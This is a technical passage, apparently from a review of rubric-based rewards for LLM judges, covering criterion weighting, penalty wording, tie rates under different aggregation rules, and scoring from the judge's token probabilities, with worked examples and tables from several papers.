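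The last fraction acts as the effective number of independent criteria. With no correlation it equals $m$, so every useful criterion helps. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5 independent ones, and twenty count as only 3.0.

The method's final step lowers the weights of criteria that tend to agree. It estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria's scores, which requires no preference labels, and sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. Each of the correlated criteria then gets about 0.75 times the weight of the third. This reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it, because two nearly identical criteria would still get about 0.71 times the third's weight each, or 1.41 times together.

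The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better response with each kind of rubric. PPE is a collection of about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
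| Split and filtered, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement on JudgeBench comes from showing the rubric writer sample responses. Splitting and filtering add about 3 points, and the correlation-based weights another 3. These weights beat weights chosen by a model by about three of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, though the similar lead on PPE was measured on far more data.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the sample responses. On JudgeBench, it was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure to another model's style of reasoning. Gemini's samples may also have contained correct solutions that GPT-4o missed, in which case they would have worked much like reference answers.

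The gains carried over to training. Training with split rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended writing and reasoning, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Rubrics written with sample responses but not split raised it to only 79.2%.

Splitting can also go too far. One PPE request asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30, including criteria for an analogy, case studies, dollar figures, a free audit and a description of the tools used, and two about search rankings. A vague criterion about concise language replaced the 100-word limit. An email could hardly meet all 30 criteria and still be short. For a trick question about how many apples are left, the final rubric adds credit for imaginative storytelling.

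### Penalties and their positive wording

A criterion can also describe an error and carry a negative weight. Shen and colleagues point out that such criteria can always be reworded as positive ones. For example, "recommends a dangerous dose", worth −2, becomes "avoids recommending a dangerous dose", worth +2. This raises every response's total by 2 points, so the ranking stays the same.

Rewording a penalty as a positive criterion does change the level of the score. Suppose a rubric has 8 points for good content and a 2-point penalty for an error, and divides the total by the points available. A response with 6 points of good content and no error scores 6/8 = 0.75 under the original wording and 8/10 = 0.80 under the positive one. If it makes the error, it scores 0.50 or 0.60, respectively. An empty response scores 0 under the original wording but 0.20 under the positive one, because it avoids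 the error by saying nothing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a study of training on medical rubrics, removes this credit by subtracting the points for avoided errors from both the total and the maximum, which returns the empty response's score to 0.

A criterion's wording can easily conflict with the sign of its weight. Two example rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published each have a Pitfall worth −1. The Pitfall for the bicarbonate question describes an error, failing to mention the risks of rapid correction, so the penalty works as intended. The Pitfall for a chemistry question begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", so a judge that read it literally would take a point from a response that avoided the error. For training, Gunjal and colleagues used positive wording and a weight of +0.9. A positive weight suits the chemistry criterion, but it would reward the omission in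 the bicarbonate criterion unless someone also reversed that criterion's wording.

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the Pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which errors will matter.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (*C2*, 2026) measured how much a poor rubric can harm a model's judgments. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models as pairwise judges and tested them on pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. The same base models wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics from 1 to 5. The comparison used 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

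Without a rubric, the judge built on Tulu 3 was right 50.3% of the time and the one built on Qwen3 61.0%. Good rubrics raised these figures to 58.5% and 74.7%, and poor ones lowered them to 39.6% and 49.3%. A rubric chosen at random made little difference. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so its ratings relied on knowing the right answer. A developer without preference labels probably couldn't identify the good rubrics as reliably.

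As a remedy, Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to judge without the misleading ones. They also trained the rubric writer to prefer rubrics that had helped. Together, the changes raised the Qwen3 judge's average on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as with rubrics from a model four times as large. The Tulu 3 judge improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, but it reached 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics. A pointwise score that only adds up verdicts counts a misleading criterion every time unless someone removes it beforehand.

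### Credit for missing content

Even a sensible criterion doesn't work if the judge gives credit too easily. In an example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to include a question about where the patient lives. The response includes only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit".

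One test used 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion but left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control, GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, and the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Compared with the control, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.5 failed to remove some of the required content, the results would overstate how often the judges give credit for generic statements alone.

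Such errors can reverse a training signal. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first is above the mean of 0.6, so GRPO makes it more likely. But if 0.2 of its score is undeserved, its true score is 0.5, which is below the corrected mean of 0.55, so GRPO should have made it less likely. When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench rubrics, its reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

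As a remedy, they tighten the wording of the criteria during training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They also have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three, so a response can't make up for missing content with a good general impression.

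With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the benchmark, from 10.56 with ordinary GRPO to 13.02. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered the score by 1.22 points, and fixing the wording and weights from the start lowered it by 3.17. But these are single training runs, and Dr. GRPO reached 13.28 without any of the method's changes.

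## Adding up pass/fail verdicts and how ties arise

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a notice telling tenants that their water will be off for a few hours. The rubric has two hard rules: the notice must give the date and time, and it must name the buildings affected. It also has three principles: the notice should be polite, advise tenants to store some water, and name a contact person. Each hard rule has a weight of 3 and each principle a weight of 1, the weights Jiang and colleagues use.

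Response A meets every criterion except the last, because it doesn't tell tenants whom to call. Response B names a contact but gives no advice on storing water. The judge's verdicts on both responses are correct, and the next step is to convert them into scores.

### The weighted share and all-or-nothing

The usual score is the weighted share of criteria passed. Response A earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the 9 available points, and so does response B. Both score 8/9, or 0.89.

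Under this rule, a response can make up for a serious failure with easier points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. For example, a notice that omits the date and time but does everything else scores 6/9. A curt notice that gives the time and the buildings but meets none of the principles also scores 6/9, although only the curt one tells tenants when the water will be off.

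Penalties in a rubric can also cause ties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. All responses whose penalties outweigh their credit therefore tie at 0, however bad they are.

The other hard rule of aggregation is all-or-nothing, which gives a response 1 if it passes every criterion and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it both to train a model and to score its benchmark, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions. In one example, a user asks for hike recommendations in the Ozarks, and the rubric has seven criteria. The response passes six but fails the one on headers, because its headers are bold but not italicized and underlined. With equal weights, its weighted share would be 6/7, or 0.86. Under all-or-nothing it scores 0, the same as a response that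 fails all seven.

He and colleagues compared the two rules by training Llama 4 Maverick with each. On their benchmark, the model met every criterion in 51.4% of cases before training, 53.6% after training on the unweighted share, and 58.1% after training on all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing reward uses the same rule as the benchmark, which requires every criterion to pass. All-or-nothing training did worse than the share in one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 56.4% against 64.4%. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for a half-and-half mix of the rewards, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

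He and colleagues suggest that the share of criteria met may be the noisier reward because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria, but those mistakes also affect all-or-nothing scoring. Their rubrics average between six and ten criteria, depending on the category. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a flawless response to an eight-criterion rubric has only a 66% chance of scoring 1 ($0.95^8$). If it were scored by the share of criteria met, the same response would lose 5% of its score on average.

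Some rules fall between the two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes conjunctive grouping, in which several criteria count as one item that a response passes only by meeting all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that sets the score to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the score is the weighted sum. Both rules would put the notice without a date below the curt one, but they would leave responses A and B tied, since each meets both hard rules and misses one principle.

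### Many verdict patterns, few totals

Five pass/fail criteria can produce $2^5 = 32$ patterns of verdicts. If the criteria have equal weights, the total depends only on the number passed, which can take just six values, from 0 to 5. Ten criteria can produce 1,024 patterns but only 11 totals.

Unequal weights preserve more of the differences. In the tenant rubric, the hard rules contribute 0, 3 or 6 points and the principles 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the 32 pass/fail patterns produce ten possible totals, from 0 to 9. Three patterns total 8, each with a different principle failed. Responses A and B have two of these patterns, so they still tie.

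Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that responses with different patterns of verdicts can get the same reward in GRPO training. Adding up the verdicts discards the differences the judge found between these responses.

Other ties arise before the verdicts are added up. Two notices can pass the same criteria even though one is much clearer than the other. Changing the weights can't break this tie, because the two notices have identical verdicts.

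### The chance of a tie

A simple model shows how often ties should occur. Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria of equal weight, and every response passes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of passing exactly $k$ criteria is then binomial:

$$P(k) = \binom{K}{k} p^k (1-p)^{K-k}.$$

Two responses tie if both pass $k$ criteria, for any $k$. The probability that both pass exactly $k$ is $P(k)^2$, so the chance of a tie is

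$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} P(k)^2.$$

With five independent criteria and a pass rate of 0.8 on each, a response passes all five with probability 0.328, four with probability 0.410 and three with probability 0.205. The probabilities that two independent responses both get each of these totals are the squares, 0.107, 0.168 and 0.042. Adding the small contribution from lower totals gives 0.32, so about one pair in three ties.

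Part of that figure comes from pairs of responses with identical verdicts on every criterion. Two responses both pass or both fail a given criterion with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so they match on all $K$ criteria with probability $\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)^K$.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a response scores 1 with probability $q = p^K$, and two responses tie with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The table compares the three quantities.

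| Criteria | Pass rate | Tie, share passed | Identical verdicts | Tie, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Longer rubrics reduce ties when the score is the share of criteria passed, but slowly. For a large number of criteria $K$ and a pass rate $p$, the chance of a tie is roughly $1/\big(2\sqrt{\pi K p(1-p)}\big)$, so halving it takes four times as many criteria. At a pass rate of 0.8, going from 10 criteria to 40 would lower it from 22% to about 11%, but would quadruple the judging cost if each criterion needs its own call.

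All-or-nothing scoring does the opposite at this pass rate, because a longer rubric makes perfect responses rarer and leaves most pairs tied at 0. The chance of a tie is lowest, at one half, when half of all responses are perfect. Llama 4 Maverick started close to that point on AdvancedIF, with 51.4% of responses meeting every criterion, which may be one reason the rule worked there. With ten criteria and a pass rate of 0.8, only 11% of responses would be perfect, and in about 40% of GRPO groups of eight, every response would get the same score, nearly always 0.

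High pass rates also change which remedies can work. With ten criteria that each have a pass rate of 0.8, most tied pairs have different verdicts, so better weights could separate many of them. With five criteria at 0.95, nearly all tied pairs have identical verdicts, usually because both responses passed everything, and no choice of weights can separate them. A policy moves toward the second case as it improves during training.

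The table gives the same calculation for the tenant rubric, again with a pass rate of 0.8, to show how often each scoring rule produces ties. The two hard rules count as one item of weight 6 under conjunctive grouping and as the essential criteria under the gate.

| Rule | Responses A and B | Notice with no date | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 8/9 each | 6/9 | 0.22 |
| Hard rules grouped | 8/9 each | 3/9 | 0.23 |
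| Gate on hard rules | 8/9 each | 0 | 0.30 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 each | 0 | 0.56 |

Weights of 3 and 1 lower the chance of a tie from 0.32, the figure for five equally weighted criteria. Grouping the hard rules adds almost no ties and prevents a response from making up for a missing date by satisfying principles. The gate adds more ties because it gives 0 to every response that breaks a hard rule, which 36% of responses do in this model.

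### Shared difficulty

The model applies the same pass rate to every criterion, response and request. Yazdani and colleagues use a more realistic model from educational testing, in which a response's chance of passing depends on its quality and on the criterion's difficulty. Criteria also differ in how sharply they separate good responses from poor ones.

Some criteria are easy or hard for every response to a request. Nearly all the notices will be polite, and most will lack a contact person if the landlord never told the chatbot whom tenants should call. Such criteria rarely separate two responses, so fewer criteria help to prevent ties than the rubric lists. If five equally weighted criteria each have a pass rate of 0.8, the chance of a tie is 0.32. If three are always met and the other two have a pass rate of 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the chance of a tie rises to 0.375. If four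 are always met and one is never met, the average is again 0.8 and every pair ties.

Requests differ in difficulty too. If half have a pass rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average pass rate is 0.8 and the average chance of a tie is 0.45. Ties are more common than they would be if every request had a pass rate of 0.8, because the easy requests add more ties than the harder ones remove.

Ties can become less common when responses to the same request differ in quality. If half of the responses to each request are strong, with a pass rate of 0.95, and half are weak, with 0.65, the chance of a tie is 0.31, slightly below the simple model's figure. The pass rates are the same as in the previous example, but here a strong response is often compared with a weak one, and their totals usually differ. The average pass rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a rubric will produce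 ties.

### Measured tie rates

Jiang and colleagues counted ties on two sets of response pairs, using hard aggregation with the weights of 3 and 1. On InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, 140 of 488 pairs tied (28.7%), and on IFBench, 115 of 444 did (25.9%). In every pair, one response is labeled as better, so these ties can't be explained by the responses being equally good. Jiang and colleagues built the InfoBench pairs by sampling two responses to the same prompt and using the benchmark's official verifier to find the constraints that each one violated.

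Rubrics with fewer pass/fail criteria produce more ties. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the rubrics in the training data average 4.9 criteria, of which 56%, or just under three per rubric, are hard rules with pass/fail verdicts. Hard rules alone gave the 41–42% tie rate mentioned earlier. The simple model gives 42% for three equal criteria at a pass rate of 0.8, but the paper doesn't report its pass rate, so the close match may be luck. The system also scores principles from 0 to 100 and uses these scores to order responses that meet the same number of hard rules. With those scores included, only 3.5% of chat pairs and 4.1% of instruction-following pairs tied on RubricBench, a benchmark with expert rubrics.

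For training, the relevant ties are those within a GRPO group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measure them in two ways. The tie rate among pairs is the fraction of response pairs in a group that have identical scores, averaged over groups. For $N$ groups, where group $g$ has $m_g$ responses with scores $r_{g,1}, \dots, r_{g,m_g}$, it is

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{g} \frac{\text{number of pairs } a<b \text{ with } r_{g,a} = r_{g,b}}{m_g(m_g-1)/2}.$$

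The uniformity rate is the fraction of groups in which every response has the same score.

Their example is a group of eight responses, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The six equal scores form 15 tied pairs out of the group's 28, so the tie rate is 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from this group because the scores are not all equal. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.26, which gives advantages of +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. Training strongly discourages the worst response and mildly encourages the top six, but it does not favor any of those six over the others.

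Zhang and colleagues recorded both rates over the first 80 steps of training on medical and scientific questions, with two small policies and two judges. When the judge marked each criterion in a separate call, with an explanation before each verdict, 26.3% to 38.0% of pairs tied and 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were uniform. They did only one training run per setting.

The tie rates are close to the simple model's 0.32 for five criteria at a pass rate of 0.8, but uniform groups are far more common than it predicts. Under that model, only about one group of eight in a thousand would be uniform. If half the requests had a pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.65, 6.4% of groups would be uniform, which is within the measured range. Differences in difficulty between requests are therefore a plausible explanation, and they would concentrate ties in certain groups, which the tie rate among pairs doesn't show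 on its own.

Marking all criteria in one call instead of separately usually increased ties, especially with the weaker judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one scientific setting with this judge, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The Qwen judge also passed more criteria when it marked them together, which would push more responses toward the same high totals. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the tie rate rose by at most 7 percentage points and fell very slightly in one setting.

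Leaving out the judge's explanations had nearly as large an effect in one medical setting with GPT-OSS-20B, where ties rose from 34.8% to 69.4% of pairs. In the other three settings with that judge, the tie rate changed by between −2.8 and +6.3 points. A tie rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate with another, even for the same judge and questions.

### Counting ties in a judge's accuracy

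A researcher who tests a scorer on preference pairs can treat a tie as an error, give it half credit, or drop the pair from the calculation.

Let $t$ be the fraction of pairs that tie, and $a$ the scorer's accuracy on the pairs it separates. The reported accuracy is $a(1-t)$ if ties count as errors, $a(1-t) + t/2$ if they get half credit, and $a$ if the researcher drops them.

Jiang and colleagues' counts show how much this choice matters. On InfoBench, hard aggregation ordered 312 pairs correctly, ordered 36 wrongly, and tied 140. On IFBench, it ordered 255 correctly, ordered 74 wrongly, and tied 115.

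| Treatment of ties | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 63.9% | 57.4% |
| Half credit | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Dropped | 89.7% | 77.5% |

The way ties are counted changes the accuracy computed from the same verdicts by 26 points on InfoBench and 20 points on IFBench. It can also reverse a comparison between scorers. A judge that never ties and is right on 75% of InfoBench pairs would beat hard aggregation by 11 points if ties count as errors, but lose by 3 points if ties get half credit and by 15 if they are dropped.

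Half credit for a tie is natural when someone has to pick one response, because a coin flip between the two will be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues face this choice in best-of-N sampling and take the earliest response among those with the top score. Half credit fits less well when the verdicts are used to build preference pairs for training. Counting a tie as an error treats it as equally bad as a wrong ordering, even though a developer can leave out a tied pair, while a wrongly ordered pair teaches the policy the wrong preference.

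Dropping ties when calculating accuracy favors a scorer that ties on hard cases. A scorer that gives equal scores to all but the most obvious pairs could have nearly perfect accuracy and still be of little use. Reporting the tie rate next to the accuracy would reveal this.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* counts ties as errors, along with invalid judgments, so any method that breaks ties looks good. Settling the 140 InfoBench ties by coin flip would raise the expected accuracy from 63.9% to 78.3% without any new information about the responses. A tie-breaking method therefore has to be compared with random tie-breaking.

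A single paper can use several conventions for handling ties. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rank the responses within each group by how many criteria each one truly meets, then test whether a judge's scores reproduce that order. Their pairwise measure requires the better response to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Their "Exact" measure requires this of every such pair in a group, so one tie fails the whole group. Their "Top-1" measure looks only at the highest-scoring response and gives partial credit for ties. If two responses share the top score and one of them is truly the best, the group gets half a point.

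Qwen3.6-27B, giving pass/fail verdicts on the training portion of Xie and colleagues' dataset, scored 91.0% on the pairwise measure, 62.8% on Exact and 95.0% on Top-1. Mistral-7B, a much weaker judge, scored 74.1%, 31.4% and 68.1%. Ties are not the only reason for these gaps, because a single reversed pair also makes a group count as wrong under Exact.

Fan and colleagues exclude pairs in which both responses truly meet the same number of criteria. With equal weights, every tie on the remaining pairs therefore involves at least one wrong verdict. Responses A and B each meet four of the five criteria in the tenant rubric, so they would exclude this pair, and its tie would not lower any of the three measures.

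## Replacing the verdict with the judge's probability

Notices A and B tie at 8/9 because every pass counts the same, even when the judge came close to failing the notice on that criterion. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a judge writes "true" for a criterion, the probability of "true" may have been 0.97 or 0.51, but the verdict is the same. Probability-based scoring uses the probability of "true" in place of the verdict.

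### Reading the probability

One criterion is that the notice should name a contact person. The developer gives the judge the landlord's request, notice A and this criterion, and asks for "true" or "false". Without sampling a token, the developer then reads the probabilities the judge assigns to those two words as the next token. Suppose "true" has a probability of 0.34 and "false" 0.63, with the remaining 0.03 spread over all other tokens. Dividing 0.34 by 0.34 + 0.63 gives a pass probability of 0.35. The developer does the same for the other four criteria and combines the five numbers using the rubric's weights.

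Xie and colleagues follow this procedure with "Yes" and "No", asking the judge about one criterion per query. Jiang and colleagues have the judge fill in a single JSON object for the whole rubric, and read the probabilities at each place where a true/false value belongs.

Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "true", "True" and "true" with a space in front. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models grade their own answers to mathematics problems, and added up the probabilities of all tokens that matched each verdict. Loose matching picks up unrelated words: 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3 start with "no", including "not" and "November". Exact matching gave almost the same results, presumably because a judge asked for yes or no gives unrelated words very little probability.

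Reading probabilities at the wrong token position does more harm. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that check factual claims, first asked for the verdict as a single letter, but the letter wasn't always the first token. At the position where the judge wrote the letter, the main alternatives were punctuation marks and word fragments, and each of the other verdict letters had a probability below one in ten billion. Those probabilities are therefore a very poor measure of how close the judge came to a different verdict.

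Probabilities can also lead to different pass/fail decisions from the ones a model writes. On Xie and colleagues' test set with six criteria per rubric, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 51.8% of criteria, by weight, when it wrote its verdicts, and on 76.6% when they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead. Part of the gap may come from written answers that a program couldn't parse, which counted as invalid. After the same model was fine-tuned on verdicts, it scored higher with written verdicts (90.2%) than with probabilities (71.3%). For the 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, the two methods were about two points apart.

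### The formulas

Let $t$ be the probability of "true" at the verdict position and $f$ the probability of "false". The normalized probability of a pass, which Gulati and Wunder use, is

$$p = \frac{t}{t+f}.$$

Xie and colleagues instead subtract the logarithms of the two probabilities and apply the logistic function. The formula looks different but gives the same number:

$$\sigma(\log t - \log f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log t - \log f)}} = \frac{1}{1+f/t} = \frac{t}{t+f}.$$

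Jiang and colleagues use the probability margin, $d = t - f$, which runs from −1 for a certain fail to +1 for a certain pass. They put it where the verdict stood in the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k d_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If the probabilities of "true" and "false" sum to 1, then $f = 1 - t$ and $p = t$, so $d = 2p - 1$. This relation holds for every criterion and therefore for the weighted average. For example, a response whose normalized probabilities average 0.9 has a margin score of 0.8. Doubling every score and subtracting 1 doesn't change their order, so the two formulas rank responses identically.

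Best-of-N therefore picks the same response with either formula. GRPO also computes the same advantages, because its normalization cancels both the shift and the doubling. Dr. GRPO cancels only the shift, so margins would make its updates twice as large. A developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score would have to move the cutoff.

The formulas part when other tokens take some of the probability. In general,

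$$d = (t+f)(2p-1),$$

so any probability that goes elsewhere shrinks the margin toward zero, while the normalized probability ignores it. The table compares two responses on a single criterion. For the first response, "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.02, with 0.38 on other tokens. For the second, the figures are 0.80 and 0.20, with nothing left over.

| Score for the criterion | Range | First response | Second response |
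|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized probability | 0 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Margin | −1 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds, $\log(t/f)$ | unlimited | 3.40 | 1.39 |

The normalized probability ranks the first response well above the second, while the margin ranks the second slightly higher. If the missing 0.38 of probability belongs to harmless variants such as "True", the normalized probability is the better guide, although adding the variants to $t$ would fix the margin too. If it belongs to something like "partly", the smaller margin is reasonable. It seems rare for this much probability to fall outside the verdict tokens when the prompt fixes the format. In Gulati and Wunder's worst case, all but 7 of 4,883 answers had at least one verdict token among the 20 most likely tokens, the only ones they examined.

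A judge that scores on a numerical scale has a probability for each number. The usual way to combine them is the expected value,

$$S = \sum_i s_i \, P(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a possible score and $P(s_i)$ its probability. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example from a judge that rates responses from 0 to 100: with a 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", the score is 34. A pass/fail verdict is the same thing on a scale with two values. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, the expected value is the normalized probability, and if a fail is worth −1, it is the margin.

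Here too, the probabilities of the possible scores should add up to 1. If a judge puts 0.9 on "5" and 0.1 on tokens that aren't numbers, the expected score comes to 4.5, even though "5" was the only score with any probability. Probability on non-score tokens moves an expected score toward zero, the bottom of most scales, but moves a margin toward the middle of its range.

### The tenant notice again

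Suppose the judge gives the two notices these probabilities of passing, and "true" and "false" hold all the probability.

| Criterion | Weight | A: probability | A: margin | B: probability | B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Buildings affected | 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Polite | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Advice to store water | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
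| Contact person | 1 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.846** | **0.691** | **0.912** | **0.824** |

With a cutoff of 0.5, these probabilities give the same verdicts as before, so the notices still tie under hard aggregation. But B wins on margin score, 0.824 to 0.691.

Two thirds of B's lead comes from the criteria on which the verdicts differ. On the advice, A narrowly passes and B narrowly fails. On the contact person, B passes with little doubt, and A fails more firmly than B does on the advice. A person might well want to count these differences.

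The other third comes from criteria that both notices pass, mostly the hard rules. Both notices give the date and time, but B gains because the judge gave it a 0.99 probability of passing, compared with 0.97 for the other notice, and the rule's weight of 3 triples the effect. A notice either meets a hard rule or doesn't, so that difference reflects the judge's certainty, or just the wording of the notice. For a principle such as politeness, a probability of 0.60 could mean that the notice is moderately polite or that the criterion is vague, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

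The weighted average of normalized probabilities is the ordinary weighted share we would get on average if the judge drew its verdicts at random according to these probabilities. That average is 0.846 for A and 0.912 for B. Hard aggregation rounds each probability to 0 or 1 before averaging, which discards the information about close calls.

All-or-nothing scoring can also use the judge's probabilities. If the random verdicts were independent, A would pass all five criteria with probability 0.17 and B with probability 0.37, whereas the hard rule scores both 0.

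Xie and colleagues' method computes log-odds for each criterion and converts them to probabilities with the logistic function before adding them up. Adding the log-odds directly can rank responses differently, because log-odds have no upper limit. With a single criterion, log-odds and probabilities always give the same ranking.

Raising one hard rule from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 0.007 to the margin score. It adds 1.54 to the weighted average of the log-odds:

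$$\frac{3}{9}\left(\log\frac{0.9999}{0.0001} - \log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right) = \frac{9.21 - 4.60}{3} \approx 1.54.$$

In the example, the log-odds average is 2.36 for A and 3.38 for B. If the judge's probability that A gives the date and time rose from 0.97 to 0.9999, A's average would rise to 4.27 and A would win, even though it would still lack a contact person. A's margin score would rise only from 0.691 to 0.711. Adding log-odds makes sense for combining independent evidence about a single question, such as whether a patient has a disease. A rubric asks several different questions, and extra certainty about one shouldn't make up for failing another.

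### From document ranking to rubrics

The method is older than rubric rewards. The search system monoT5, from 2020, used a language model trained to answer "true" or "false" to whether a document was relevant to a query. Those answers alone couldn't rank hundreds of documents all marked "true", so monoT5 ranked documents by the normalized probability of "true".

UniEval (2022) applied the same formula to evaluating generated text. It turned each quality into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is coherent, and used the normalized probability of "Yes" as the score. Like monoT5, it used a model trained for the purpose.

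Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, applied expected values to general-purpose models using only a prompt, and gave two reasons for doing so. First, the models usually answered in whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so texts that differed slightly were tied. Second, one number often dominated, such as 3 on a five-point scale. On a collection of news summaries rated by people, expected values raised the average rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

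LLM-Rubric (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model with several questions about a text and passes the probabilities of all the possible answers, rather than just their average, to a small neural network trained to predict how particular people would rate the text. This training requires human ratings, which the simpler formulas don't. Jiang and colleagues credit G-Eval and LLM-Rubric for the idea behind their own scoring, and apply it to true/false criteria written for each request.

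In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used expected values to address a different problem, where a judge may score one response higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. They had the judge score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, rescaled the probabilities of the score tokens to add up to 1, and took the expected value. The table shows how often the scores conflicted with the same judge's pairwise choices.

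| Judge | Written score, 1–5 | Expected value, not normalized | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the expected value. TrustJudge's further changes add 0.4 to 1.6 points. The measure favors any method that breaks ties, because it counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the pairwise comparison has a winner. Random tie-breaking would remove about half of those conflicts.

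TrustJudge's published formula doesn't match its text, so it is worth checking before implementing the method. The formula applies the exponential function to the judge's probabilities, while the text applies it to logits, the raw values from which a model computes probabilities. Applying it to logits is ordinary normalization, but applying it to probabilities would produce a score of about 3.5 on a five-point scale even if the judge were certain of a 5.

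Wang, Song and colleagues still found a noticeable number of ties with expected values. They recommend adding a few more by treating two scores as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, which would also help keep GRPO from amplifying tiny gaps.

### When the judge explains itself first

Many judge prompts require an explanation before the verdict. That explanation often determines the verdict, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1.

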